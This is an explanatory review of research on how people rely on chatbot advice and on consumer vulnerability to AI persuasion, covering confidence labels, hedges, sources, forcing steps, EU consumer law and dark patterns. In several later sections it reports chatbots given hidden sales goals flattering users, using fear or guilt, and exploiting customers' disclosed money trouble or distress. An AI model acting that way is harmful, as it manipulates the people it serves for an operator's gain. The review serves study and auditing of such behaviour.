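Users can rarely change how a company trains or instructs its chatbot, so researchers have tried to help them judge its answers, for example by displaying the system's confidence, explaining its advice or making users think before they accept it. Many of these methods lead users to accept wrong advice less often, but they can also lead users to reject correct advice.

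Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both errors. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some of the advice came with a fixed reminder to verify it, some had the words the model was unsure of highlighted in red, and some argued for an answer without stating it. On the reasoning questions, people responded as follows:

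| What came with the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 44% |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people reject bad advice, but it also seems to have made them reject more good advice, although the second effect could be due to chance. Whether highlighting helps overall depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree 100 times, and the chatbot is right 80 times and the user 20. At the rates in the table, the user would make about 62 right decisions with plain advice and only 54 with highlighting. If each were right half the time, the user would make about 55 right decisions with plain advice and 57 with highlighting.

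Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between the two errors, and only on the reasoning questions. It had the same wording under every answer, so at most it prompted people to check, without indicating which answers were wrong. The improvement was barely statistically significant, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

### Displayed confidence

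A confidence display can help users more than a fixed reminder because it can differ between right and wrong answers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, moderate or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right in ten puzzles. In eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence if the advice was right and low confidence if it was wrong. In seven the labels were reversed, and in the other five the confidence was moderate.

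Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting confidence labels, but by only 2 points, which could be chance, on those with misleading labels. People were more likely to give up a right answer when wrong advice was labeled high-confidence, and more likely to keep a wrong answer when right advice was labeled low-confidence. In the second case, they kept their wrong answer far more often than they accepted the correction.

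These labels were either ideal or the reverse of the truth, so real displays should fall between the two. Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles, and some puzzles may have been easier to correct than others. But the experiment shows that people follow confidence labels without knowing whether the labels are accurate. A display can therefore do harm if the confidence it shows is wrong, and a chatbot's stated confidence can differ a good deal from what its internal activity indicates.

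Fregosi and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample from 2022, in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou improved people's accuracy by making an AI look more confident than it was. Exaggerating confidence may help people who would otherwise ignore good advice, but it should reduce accuracy when the AI is wrong.

Users can also read too much into a label. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but differed on what confidence meant. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer.

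Users may not prefer accurate confidence displays either. In the puzzle experiment, people rated advice as more useful when it sounded highly confident (2.48 out of 4) than when it did not (1.87). The accuracy of the confidence label made little difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A company that relied on such ratings would have more reason to make its chatbot sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

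### Doubt in words

Chatbots can also express doubt in words, and their wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's". The effect of phrases in between is harder to predict. People relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, compared with 68% for "I would answer it's". The difference between these two phrases may be due to chance, because the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

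People also interpret the same expression of likelihood differently depending on the event it describes. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), they take it to mean a higher chance when the event is common than when it is rare, and when two events are equally common, they take it to mean a higher chance for the more severe one. If a chatbot calls two equally common side effects "possible", a patient may therefore conclude that the more serious one is more likely.

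Hedges can help users judge when to trust a system if they fall on the statements that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged all of an AI partner's wrong statements and none of its right ones. People then accepted 34% of the wrong statements instead of 59%, and their acceptance of right ones hardly changed. But when the system chose what to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on right statements, and acceptance of these dropped from 87% to 49%. With the system's hedges, people were about as good at telling right statements from wrong ones as they had been with no hedges.

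### Explanations and sources

An explanation should help users find the flaw in a wrong answer because it gives them reasons to examine. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by giving 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers attributed to an AI called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

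| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. People still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when sources were given.

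Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time and those who didn't were right 24% of the time. People who click may already be more careful, however. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support.

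Self-contradictory explanations did help people reject wrong answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. A reader can compare two numbers in seconds, whereas checking a consistent but false explanation may take longer than looking up the answer. Similarly, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

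An assistant could also adapt its explanations to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* describes an assistant that gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Underreliance among people with low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance among people with high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. But this approach requires the assistant to track each user's trust, and a seller could use the same information to decide whom to pressure.

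### Steps that make users think first

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or pause briefly before settling on a diagnosis. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. The compulsory check button in Liao and Sundar's health experiment worked similarly.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, using advice and explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Others got the advice and explanation immediately.

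When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing step. Forcing steps raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing steps recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Across all meals, however, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing steps (57%) as without them (56%). Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, this implies that people with forcing steps did slightly worse when the advice was right, at about 67% instead of 72%. Part of the gain therefore seems to have come from people doubting all advice more.

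The forcing steps were also more useful to people who enjoy thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often participants chose both the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement despite wrong advice. Among people who enjoy thinking, the steps raised this rate from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Later results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on their judgments. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing steps made overreliance worse. Asking users questions may be more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people were better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answers.

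### Training and fewer humanlike cues

Training can show users where a system fails before they need its advice. Most of the evidence on training comes from older automation. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust to a system's abilities. A training phase helped in one of them, while another found that teaching people how a system worked helped less than explaining its decisions. Feedback on performance improved calibration in some studies and had no effect in others.

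Training that shows people errors could make them too suspicious. In one reviewed experiment, people thought a system was less reliable if it had dropped from perfect reliability to 80% than if it had been at 80% throughout. Trainers should probably show errors from the start, and about as often as they occur in real use. A course that showed only a chatbot's mistakes would teach people to distrust it in general. Training also goes out of date when a new version of the system replaces the old one, as users' own experience does.

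Results across the 96 publications are also mixed. Displays of uncertainty and updates on a system's reliability often helped, but some increased people's workload. One of the better results came from Okamura and Yamada, who showed people a cue only when they were relying on the system too much or too little. These people did better than those who saw information about the system's performance all the time.

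Many of the studies measured calibration poorly. They often tested only whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one, which can be true even if people trust both too much. Only 18 of the publications compared people's reliance with what would have been ideal, and none reported a field study. Wischnewski and colleagues finished their search in November 2022, days before the release of ChatGPT. Newer experiments with language models more often count both overreliance and underreliance, but they have not produced a remedy that works reliably across tasks. They also studied recruited participants instead of customers.

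Making a chatbot less humanlike does not slow users down. But a neutral name or tone is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can only lower trust in both, if it affects trust at all. Wischnewski and colleagues treat humanlikeness as a source of unwarranted trust because it does not make a system more reliable. The studies they review found mixed effects. In one, people found more humanlike systems more trustworthy. In another, people found them more benevolent but did not rely on them more. A third found no effect. A plainer style might still protect people from false health claims like those in Liao and Sundar's experiment. But banning the word "I" would also rule out phrases such as "I'm not sure", which can usefully make people more cautious.

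### A warning from a separate program

Users can't rely on a chatbot with a hidden sales goal to warn them about its own advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore built AI Watchdog, a separate program that uses its own language model to look for manipulation in a conversation. It appears as an animated dog beside the chat and barks when it finds possible manipulation.

To test it, they had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use manipulation in ten of its 28 replies. It flattered participants, favoured a brand, claimed human memories, slipped in topics they had not raised, and encouraged harmful choices. The five groups differed in the help they received:

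| Help against manipulation | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference. For example, 50% of people without help chose a hotel that the chatbot praised despite its lower ratings and higher price than the alternative, compared with 13% of people who got dismissible warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so the briefings may also work, and the experiment doesn't establish that requiring a reply made the warnings less effective.

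Participants could flag messages they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten messages. The dismissible warnings did not clearly increase flagging or people's reported awareness of manipulation. People may have seen little point in flagging a message that had already triggered a warning, so these measures could understate how much manipulation they noticed.

Noticing manipulation did not guarantee resisting it. People flagged the chatbot's claims of human memories most often, at 14%, but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. Participants who were better at recognising misinformation flagged more messages, but it was not clear that they followed fewer suggestions. Many people in the Murakami experiment noticed the steering but were still influenced by it, and "Sponsored" labels did little to protect people in the bookshop.

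The experiment does not show whether the warnings helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones, because the researchers counted only responses to manipulative suggestions. People may have rejected good suggestions too, since the program also issued about four warnings per person about replies meant to be harmless. Such a program also has to read private conversations, and its owner could use it to steer people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits and a version that runs on the user's device.

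### Who pays for caution

Many remedies take up users' time even when the advice is right. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and makes the user wait 30 seconds for each answer, or 50 minutes in total. In the meal experiment, forcing steps made people an average of 16 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. If the wait has the same effect, the user will accept about one fewer of the five wrong answers. The wait may be worthwhile for questions about medicines, but hardly for film trivia.

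Checking sources also takes time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who clicked on a source spent 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. People who dislike this kind of effort have to spend that time too, but they seem to gain less from being made to think.

The main drawback for the operator is the risk of annoying customers. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people found the advice less helpful when it came with any of the three additions, even the short reminder. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. An operator that wants good ratings therefore has a reason to avoid the most effective remedies.

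Researchers have proposed "selective frictions", which would slow users down only at certain points. A chatbot that did this only for doubtful answers would waste less of people's time, but this remedy also depends on accurate confidence estimates to identify those answers.

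## Whether the experiments measure consumer vulnerability

Warnings and forced pauses take up every user's time, so it would help to know whether some customers need protection more than others. Consumer vulnerability is a greater than ordinary risk of being harmed by a commercial practice because of who one is or the situation one is in. Few of the experiments described so far can show who carries that risk, because most report the average difference between people who were exposed to some influence and people who were not.

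### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Studies of manipulation and vulnerability can measure four different things:

- the average effect, which is how much an influence changes choices across everyone who meets it
- the difference in effect, which is how much more it changes one group's choices than another's
- the harm, which is what people lose as a result
- targeting, which is whether a business or its software singles out people in a weak position

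Suppose half of a shop's customers have savings and half do not, and 20% of each group buy an extended warranty. The shop redesigns its checkout page, and the share rises to 40% in both groups. The average effect is 20 percentage points, and the groups are equally susceptible. A different page might raise the share to 30% among customers with savings and 50% among those without. The average effect is still 20 points, but the effect is 10 points for customers with savings and 30 points for those without. A study that reported only the average would show the same result for both pages.

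Harm can be unequal even when susceptibility is equal. If two customers each buy a €60 warranty they never use, the one who goes overdrawn and owes her bank a fee loses more. A third may be glad of the warranty when her laptop breaks, so a rise in purchases does not prove that anyone was harmed. The bookshop experiments, in which titles were randomly sponsored, measured an average effect but not harm. The experiment on advisers with hidden financial goals came closer to measuring harm, because one option was worse than the other.

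Targeting depends on what the shop does, not on how its customers respond. The shop targets people without savings if it shows the new page only to them, or if its chatbot turns their money worries into a sales argument, even if they ignore that argument. The second checkout page affects one group three times as much, but the shop isn't targeting that group because it shows the page to everyone.

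A difference in effect between two groups is much harder to measure than the average effect. If the groups are equal in size, each contains only half the participants, so chance affects each group's result more, and the difference between the two results contains the errors of both. The margin of error is about twice as wide as for the average effect, and halving it takes four times as many people. The difference is usually also smaller than the average effect. In the example, a researcher needs about 160 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point average effect. For the same chance of detecting a five-point difference between the groups, such as rises to 37.5% and 42.5%, she needs about 10,000, or about 28,000 if people without savings make up only a tenth of her sample.

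The choice of scale can also change which group looks more susceptible. If purchase rates rise from 20% to 40% in one group and from 5% to 15% in another, the first group has the larger increase in percentage points, but the second has the larger increase as a ratio, because its rate tripled while the first group's doubled. Percentage points are better for counting how many extra people bought something, but many studies report ratios.

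### What European law asks

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law on how businesses may sell to consumers, the fairness of a practice normally depends on its likely effect on an average consumer, an imagined person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the standard is an average member of that group. A further test protects vulnerable consumers when a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of an identifiable group that is especially open to it because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could have foreseen this.

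A court can apply these legal tests without looking at any experiment. Still, the average-consumer test corresponds roughly to the average effect, while the vulnerable-consumer test presupposes a difference between groups. Read literally, the second test would not help the customers without savings, because a lack of money is not an infirmity or a matter of age.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator must therefore show both exploitation and actual or likely significant harm, and a study of purchase rates provides evidence of neither. A chatbot that used someone's poverty to sell her a €60 warranty might escape the ban because the loss was too small.

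Some scholars think the law should not single out particular groups of consumers as vulnerable. Helberger and colleagues argued in 2021 that vulnerability in digital markets is a "universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility to (the exploitation of) power imbalances" (quoted in Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*). An online shop designs the page, records what each customer does and can adjust what she sees next, while she sees only her own version. Ryan Calo had gone further in 2014, arguing that sellers with enough data can create vulnerabilities as well as find them.

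Evidence about ordinary errors of judgment gives this theory some support. Zac and colleagues describe a survey by Stango and Zinman in which the median American consumer showed 10 of 17 decision-making biases. The biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated, so education is a poor guide to who is vulnerable.

Consumers can be biased without losing anything as a result, and calling everyone vulnerable doesn't help an authority decide whom to protect first. The theory that everyone is vulnerable is also hard to test with experiments, because it is mainly about the power that shops have over customers. Large effects would fit the theory whether or not they were equal across groups, as long as no group was immune.

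The European Commission has proposed rules that borrow from both views. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It is not law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force.

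The proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate any consumers, which fits the theory that everyone is vulnerable. It would keep a separate test for vulnerable consumers but extend the list of causes to disability, age, credulity and any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances, and not only membership of a category, can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness or a month short of money probably would not be grave enough.

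Sibony and colleagues also point out that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision under the text. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye could therefore fall under the rules even if it sells her nothing at that moment.

Other parts of the proposal are narrower. It would forbid harmful personalised pricing based on profiling only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader would not have to collect data to find out. The Commission's impact assessment preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not contain one.

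Lobbying over these definitions began well before November. The consumer organisation BEUC asked for a new definition of the average consumer in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). DSA Observatory (2026) proposed stating explicitly that a trader who exploits "digital vulnerability" breaches professional diligence, the standard of care the law expects of businesses. *Digital Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, argues against such changes on the grounds that the existing tests are flexible enough and that new ones would leave businesses unsure which test applied.

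The estimates of harm in this debate are totals, so they don't show whether the losses fall mainly on a few people or are spread thinly over everyone. BEUC puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission expects its measures to prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses, including the value of lost time.

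### Dark patterns and education

The best-known evidence of unequal susceptibility comes from Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They showed large samples of American adults a plan and varied how hard the website made it to decline. Compared with a control group, people who faced mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to remain enrolled, and those who faced aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. The aggressive versions angered people but the mild ones did not, so a company could use the mild ones with little risk to its reputation. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild versions than well-educated people.

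This experiment measured an average effect and a difference between groups, but it did not measure what enrolment would have cost anyone. The researchers also supplied the designs and showed them to people at random, so the study provides no evidence on whether real companies aim dark patterns at less educated customers.

The European Commission's 2022 study, *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, also found a difference between vulnerable and average consumers. According to Zac and colleagues, vulnerable consumers who met dark patterns were more likely to make "inconsistent" choices, meaning choices that did not match their own preferences. Counting these choices comes closer to measuring harm than counting purchases does.

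As stated, the result compares how often two groups chose badly, not how much the dark patterns changed their choices. If vulnerable consumers made inconsistent choices 30% of the time on a plain website and 50% of the time on a manipulative one, while average consumers went from 25% to 45%, the dark patterns would have had the same effect on both groups. The vulnerable group would still make more bad choices, and a regulator might reasonably care about that, but the difference would have existed before anyone manipulated them. UOC's *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union* reports the study's broader conclusion that dark patterns were common among traders of all sizes and led people into choices they would not otherwise have made.

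Zac and colleagues, by contrast, found strong evidence that people in all groups were susceptible to dark patterns, and only weak evidence that income, education or age made a difference. They built a fictitious trading platform that sold a financial product and used it to test three dark patterns. One shamed people for refusing, another gave the seller's preferred option a bolder colour, and the third made the offer easy to accept and tedious to decline.

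Given the sample sizes discussed above, weak evidence of a difference doesn't show that there is none. Both results may also be right. Luguri and Strahilevitz found their difference with mild dark patterns on one kind of offer, and education may matter more when an interface confuses people than when it embarrasses them. Studies of who can spot a dark pattern don't settle the question. Di Geronimo and colleagues found no correlation between this ability and age, employment or education, but many people in the shopping experiments noticed that a chatbot was steering them and followed it anyway.

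Unlike most earlier researchers, Zac and colleagues asked for payment straight away, and this extra step made the dark patterns less effective. They conclude that people are most at risk on sites that already store their card details and need only one click. On this evidence, a well-paid graduate with a saved card may be easier to exploit than a pensioner who has to fetch hers. A survey that records age and income but not whether the site has saved the person's card details would miss this difference.

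### Anxious adolescents and friendly chatbots

Children are the clearest example of a group the law treats as vulnerable, but few chatbot experiments include them. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project. The relational chatbot expressed feelings and commitment ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). The transparent one was also kind, but it wrote more factually and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

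Among the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. For parents choosing on their child's behalf, the figures were 53.4% and 28.8%. The children also rated the relational chatbot as more humanlike, more trustworthy and emotionally closer. The researchers conclude that both chatbots seemed similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But the gap between the average helpfulness ratings (0.41 points out of 5) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was significant, so the children may have found the relational chatbot more helpful too.

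Children who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, but there was no significant difference in depression. On a scale where the average child scores 50 and most score between 40 and 60, anxiety averaged 51.3 in the relational group and 44.9 in the transparent group. The children who preferred the relational chatbot were therefore about as anxious as the average child, and the gap comes mostly from the roughly 35 who chose the transparent one, who were less anxious than average.

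The study shows who finds a friendly style appealing, but not whose behaviour it changes, because nobody talked to a chatbot and liking a transcript is very different from depending on an app. The analysis also grouped children by preference and then compared their distress. To measure susceptibility, researchers would group children by distress first, then test whether a relational chatbot changed the behaviour of the distressed group more. The appeal to unhappy children could even be a benefit if the conversations helped them. The result is a good reason to run that experiment, but it can't support a reliable estimate of the risk.

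### Manipulative cues in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues had enough participants to look for differences between sizeable groups. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-work platforms in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and asked them to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it only to pursue the goal without deceiving.

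In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when researchers asked it to be manipulative, and 8.8% did when they didn't. The cues included appeals to fear or guilt, attacks on outsiders and false urgency. The higher rate did not make the model reliably more persuasive. On policy, both versions were more persuasive than the cards, but neither was clearly more persuasive than the other. The manipulative version did better on a few measures in finance and health. Participants changed their views and actions less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and changed their beliefs more often when the model attacked outsiders or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting.

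An audit that counts manipulative cues therefore gives little indication of how many people a model will sway.

Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed statistically significant differences, while the British and American results were often similar. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to sign, pay or otherwise commit themselves, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

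Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another. But because these tests pooled the people who had talked to the model with those who had read the cards, the results show that outcomes differed between countries, without showing whether the model's effect did. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions to begin with, the same difference would appear even if the chatbot had influenced everyone equally. The researchers could measure unequal susceptibility by subtracting each country's result with the cards from its result with the chatbot and comparing what remains.

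Participants could lose only part of a small bonus, which they could give up for a fictitious charity, fund or supplement. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the stakes were low because researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment. They leave the study of manipulation tailored to vulnerable people for future work.

### Whether a chatbot aims at weakness

A model can target a customer's weakness whether or not the customer gives in, so researchers can study targeting without human participants. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 invented situations, each with two options. In one, an airline customer who says she is very short of money asks whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it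 to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

The researchers recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal, then instructed it to promote the other one, so that any shift came from the instruction. Customers revealed one of four weaknesses: distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge, or having nobody to ask. Each of these messages had a counterpart with the opposite statement, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two other language models judged whether a reply exploited what the customer had said, that is, whether it used the statement as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, decide at once or stop asking others.

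A simple count of exploitative replies would overstate targeting, because a model with something to sell may use whatever the customer mentions. It can tell a rich customer that she can easily afford the upgrade. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences measure:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, weak customer) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, matched customer)

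Suppose the sales goal raises the rate of exploitative replies from 5% to 25% for customers who are short of money, and from 3% to 13% for customers who are not. The rises are 20 and 10 points, so targeting, the difference between them, is 10 points. If the rises were equal, targeting would be zero.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the operator's option, and 12 used disclosed distress or money trouble to do it. With a plainly worded goal, targeting across the nine open models averaged 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. These averages rose to 15.8 and 11.6 when the researchers offered the models points for each success and told them to consider the customer's fears. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 21.6 and 19.4 with the plain goal alone.

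Models did not exploit every weakness. Having nobody to ask made no difference, and models exploited customers who admitted to knowing little slightly less than those who said they were knowledgeable, perhaps because flattering an expert is an easy way to sell. Giving a model a sales goal also does not always lead it to target weak customers, since two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the operator's option. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in about a third of replies, but it exploited customers with money trouble less than those without, and it advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was meant to sell.

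When the researchers told the open models to hide the goal by writing like neutral advisers, the models promoted the operator's option about half as often. They also stopped targeting customers in distress, but their targeting of customers with money trouble stayed at 10.2 points.

Auditors who see only the conversation can detect some exploitative promotion. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on customers' messages and the replies, and it distinguished exploitative promotion from ordinary sales talk with 83% accuracy. The detector missed more cases when the customer was in a weak position, possibly because comforting and manipulative sentences share most of their words.

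The study measures targeting well, at least in single replies to English messages with two options. People found it hard to agree on what counts as exploitation, so the exact rates are less certain than the differences between models. The sales goal always contradicted the model's own advice, which makes the situation worse than in a shop whose product suits the customer. The main limitation is that no human made a choice. A person short of money might accept the voucher, or the reference to her finances might discourage her, as appeals to guilt may have done to people in the policy conversations.

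### What each study reaches, and whom the samples miss

| Study | Average effect | Difference between groups | Harm | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luguri and Strahilevitz | Yes | Yes, by education | No | No |
| Commission's 2022 study | Yes | Partly: vulnerable people chose badly more often | Partly: choices against people's own preferences | No |
| Zac and colleagues | Yes | Tested, with weak evidence of any | No | No |
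| Kim, Xie and Yang | Only on opinions of a transcript | No | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Partly: outcomes by country | Only small stakes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies measures whether vulnerable people suffer real losses when a chatbot tries to exploit them. The subgroup figures from the contests between AI and human persuaders do not measure this either.

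Larger samples of the usual kind would help only partly. Strahilevitz (2022) told California's privacy regulator that the samples in the dark-pattern experiments matched the online population of American adults in race, age, gender, region and education. That is better than most chatbot research, but it leaves out people who are offline and can't correct for unmatched traits such as debt, loneliness or early dementia. People who take surveys for money can read instructions, manage an account and pass attention checks. Many have also taken part in enough experiments to suspect a trick. The adolescent study required a parent who used a paid-survey platform and a child willing to fill in a questionnaire, so it probably missed many of the most isolated children.

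Missing a group of this kind can barely change an average. Suppose a sales chatbot shifts the choices of 5% of the population by 60 percentage points and everyone else's by 10. The true average effect is 12.5 points. If the susceptible people make up only 1% of a sample, the measured average will be about 10.5 points, only 2 points too low. But a sample of 1,000 would contain just ten of them, too few for the researchers to notice that the chatbot affected them six times as much as everyone else.

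Vulnerability is also often temporary. Someone who has just lost her job may be easy to exploit for a few months, when she is also less likely to fill in surveys about fictional investments. Researchers could recruit people who face a real decision under pressure, such as customers whose flight an airline has just cancelled, and compare an assistant that has a hidden goal with one that doesn't. But the same ethical limit applies, because the assistant would persuade some of them to give up money they need. Businesses already hold records of chats, refunds and complaints from such customers, and an auditor with access to them could look for losses that no researcher would be allowed to cause.

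## Whether the findings hold for systems that speak

Almost all the experiments described so far took place in writing, but people now also talk to these systems aloud. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI's Poker Face* that OpenAI has released GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, to ordinary users. If the bookshop gave its chatbot a voice, the results from typed conversations might no longer apply.

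### What speech adds and removes

A voice has pitch, pace and volume, and listeners infer gender, age and mood from it. A speaker can use these features to persuade without changing a word. In *Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) report four experiments with human speakers and argue that changes of voice can increase influence, whereas persuasive wording often fails. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is voice really persuasive?* that this is partly because the speakers seem more confident. People trusted a model's written answers more when the answers opened with "I am sure". A confident voice might have the same effect without giving listeners a particular phrase to be suspicious of.

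A voice can also lead people to think there is a mind behind the words. In four experiments published in 2016, the psychologists Schroeder and Epley found that people were more likely to think a human had written a computer's script if they heard it spoken, and more likely to mistake a person's words for a machine's if they only read them. Ischen and colleagues name pace and intonation among the cues that matter. But Schroeder and Epley's participants had to guess where the words came from, while customers usually know they are talking to a machine.

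Speech also makes a reply harder to check. A reader can skim a long reply, go back to the price and compare two descriptions side by side, but a listener hears each word once, at a pace the system sets. Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in text, but a loudspeaker without a screen can't show links. A "Sponsored" label becomes a single spoken word that a customer may miss. Labels protected customers so little in the bookshop, though, that missing one may not matter much.

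### Whether a voice makes an answer more believable

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (*Believing Anthropomorphism*, 2024) tested how a voice and the word "I" affected 2,165 American adults. Participants asked a simulated language model 20 fixed questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same written answers, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

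People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more humanlike, but by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. The voice did not change how trustworthy they considered the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they would check the answers elsewhere.

The word "I" had no general effect. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert in the medication answers and a personal opinion in the career answers.

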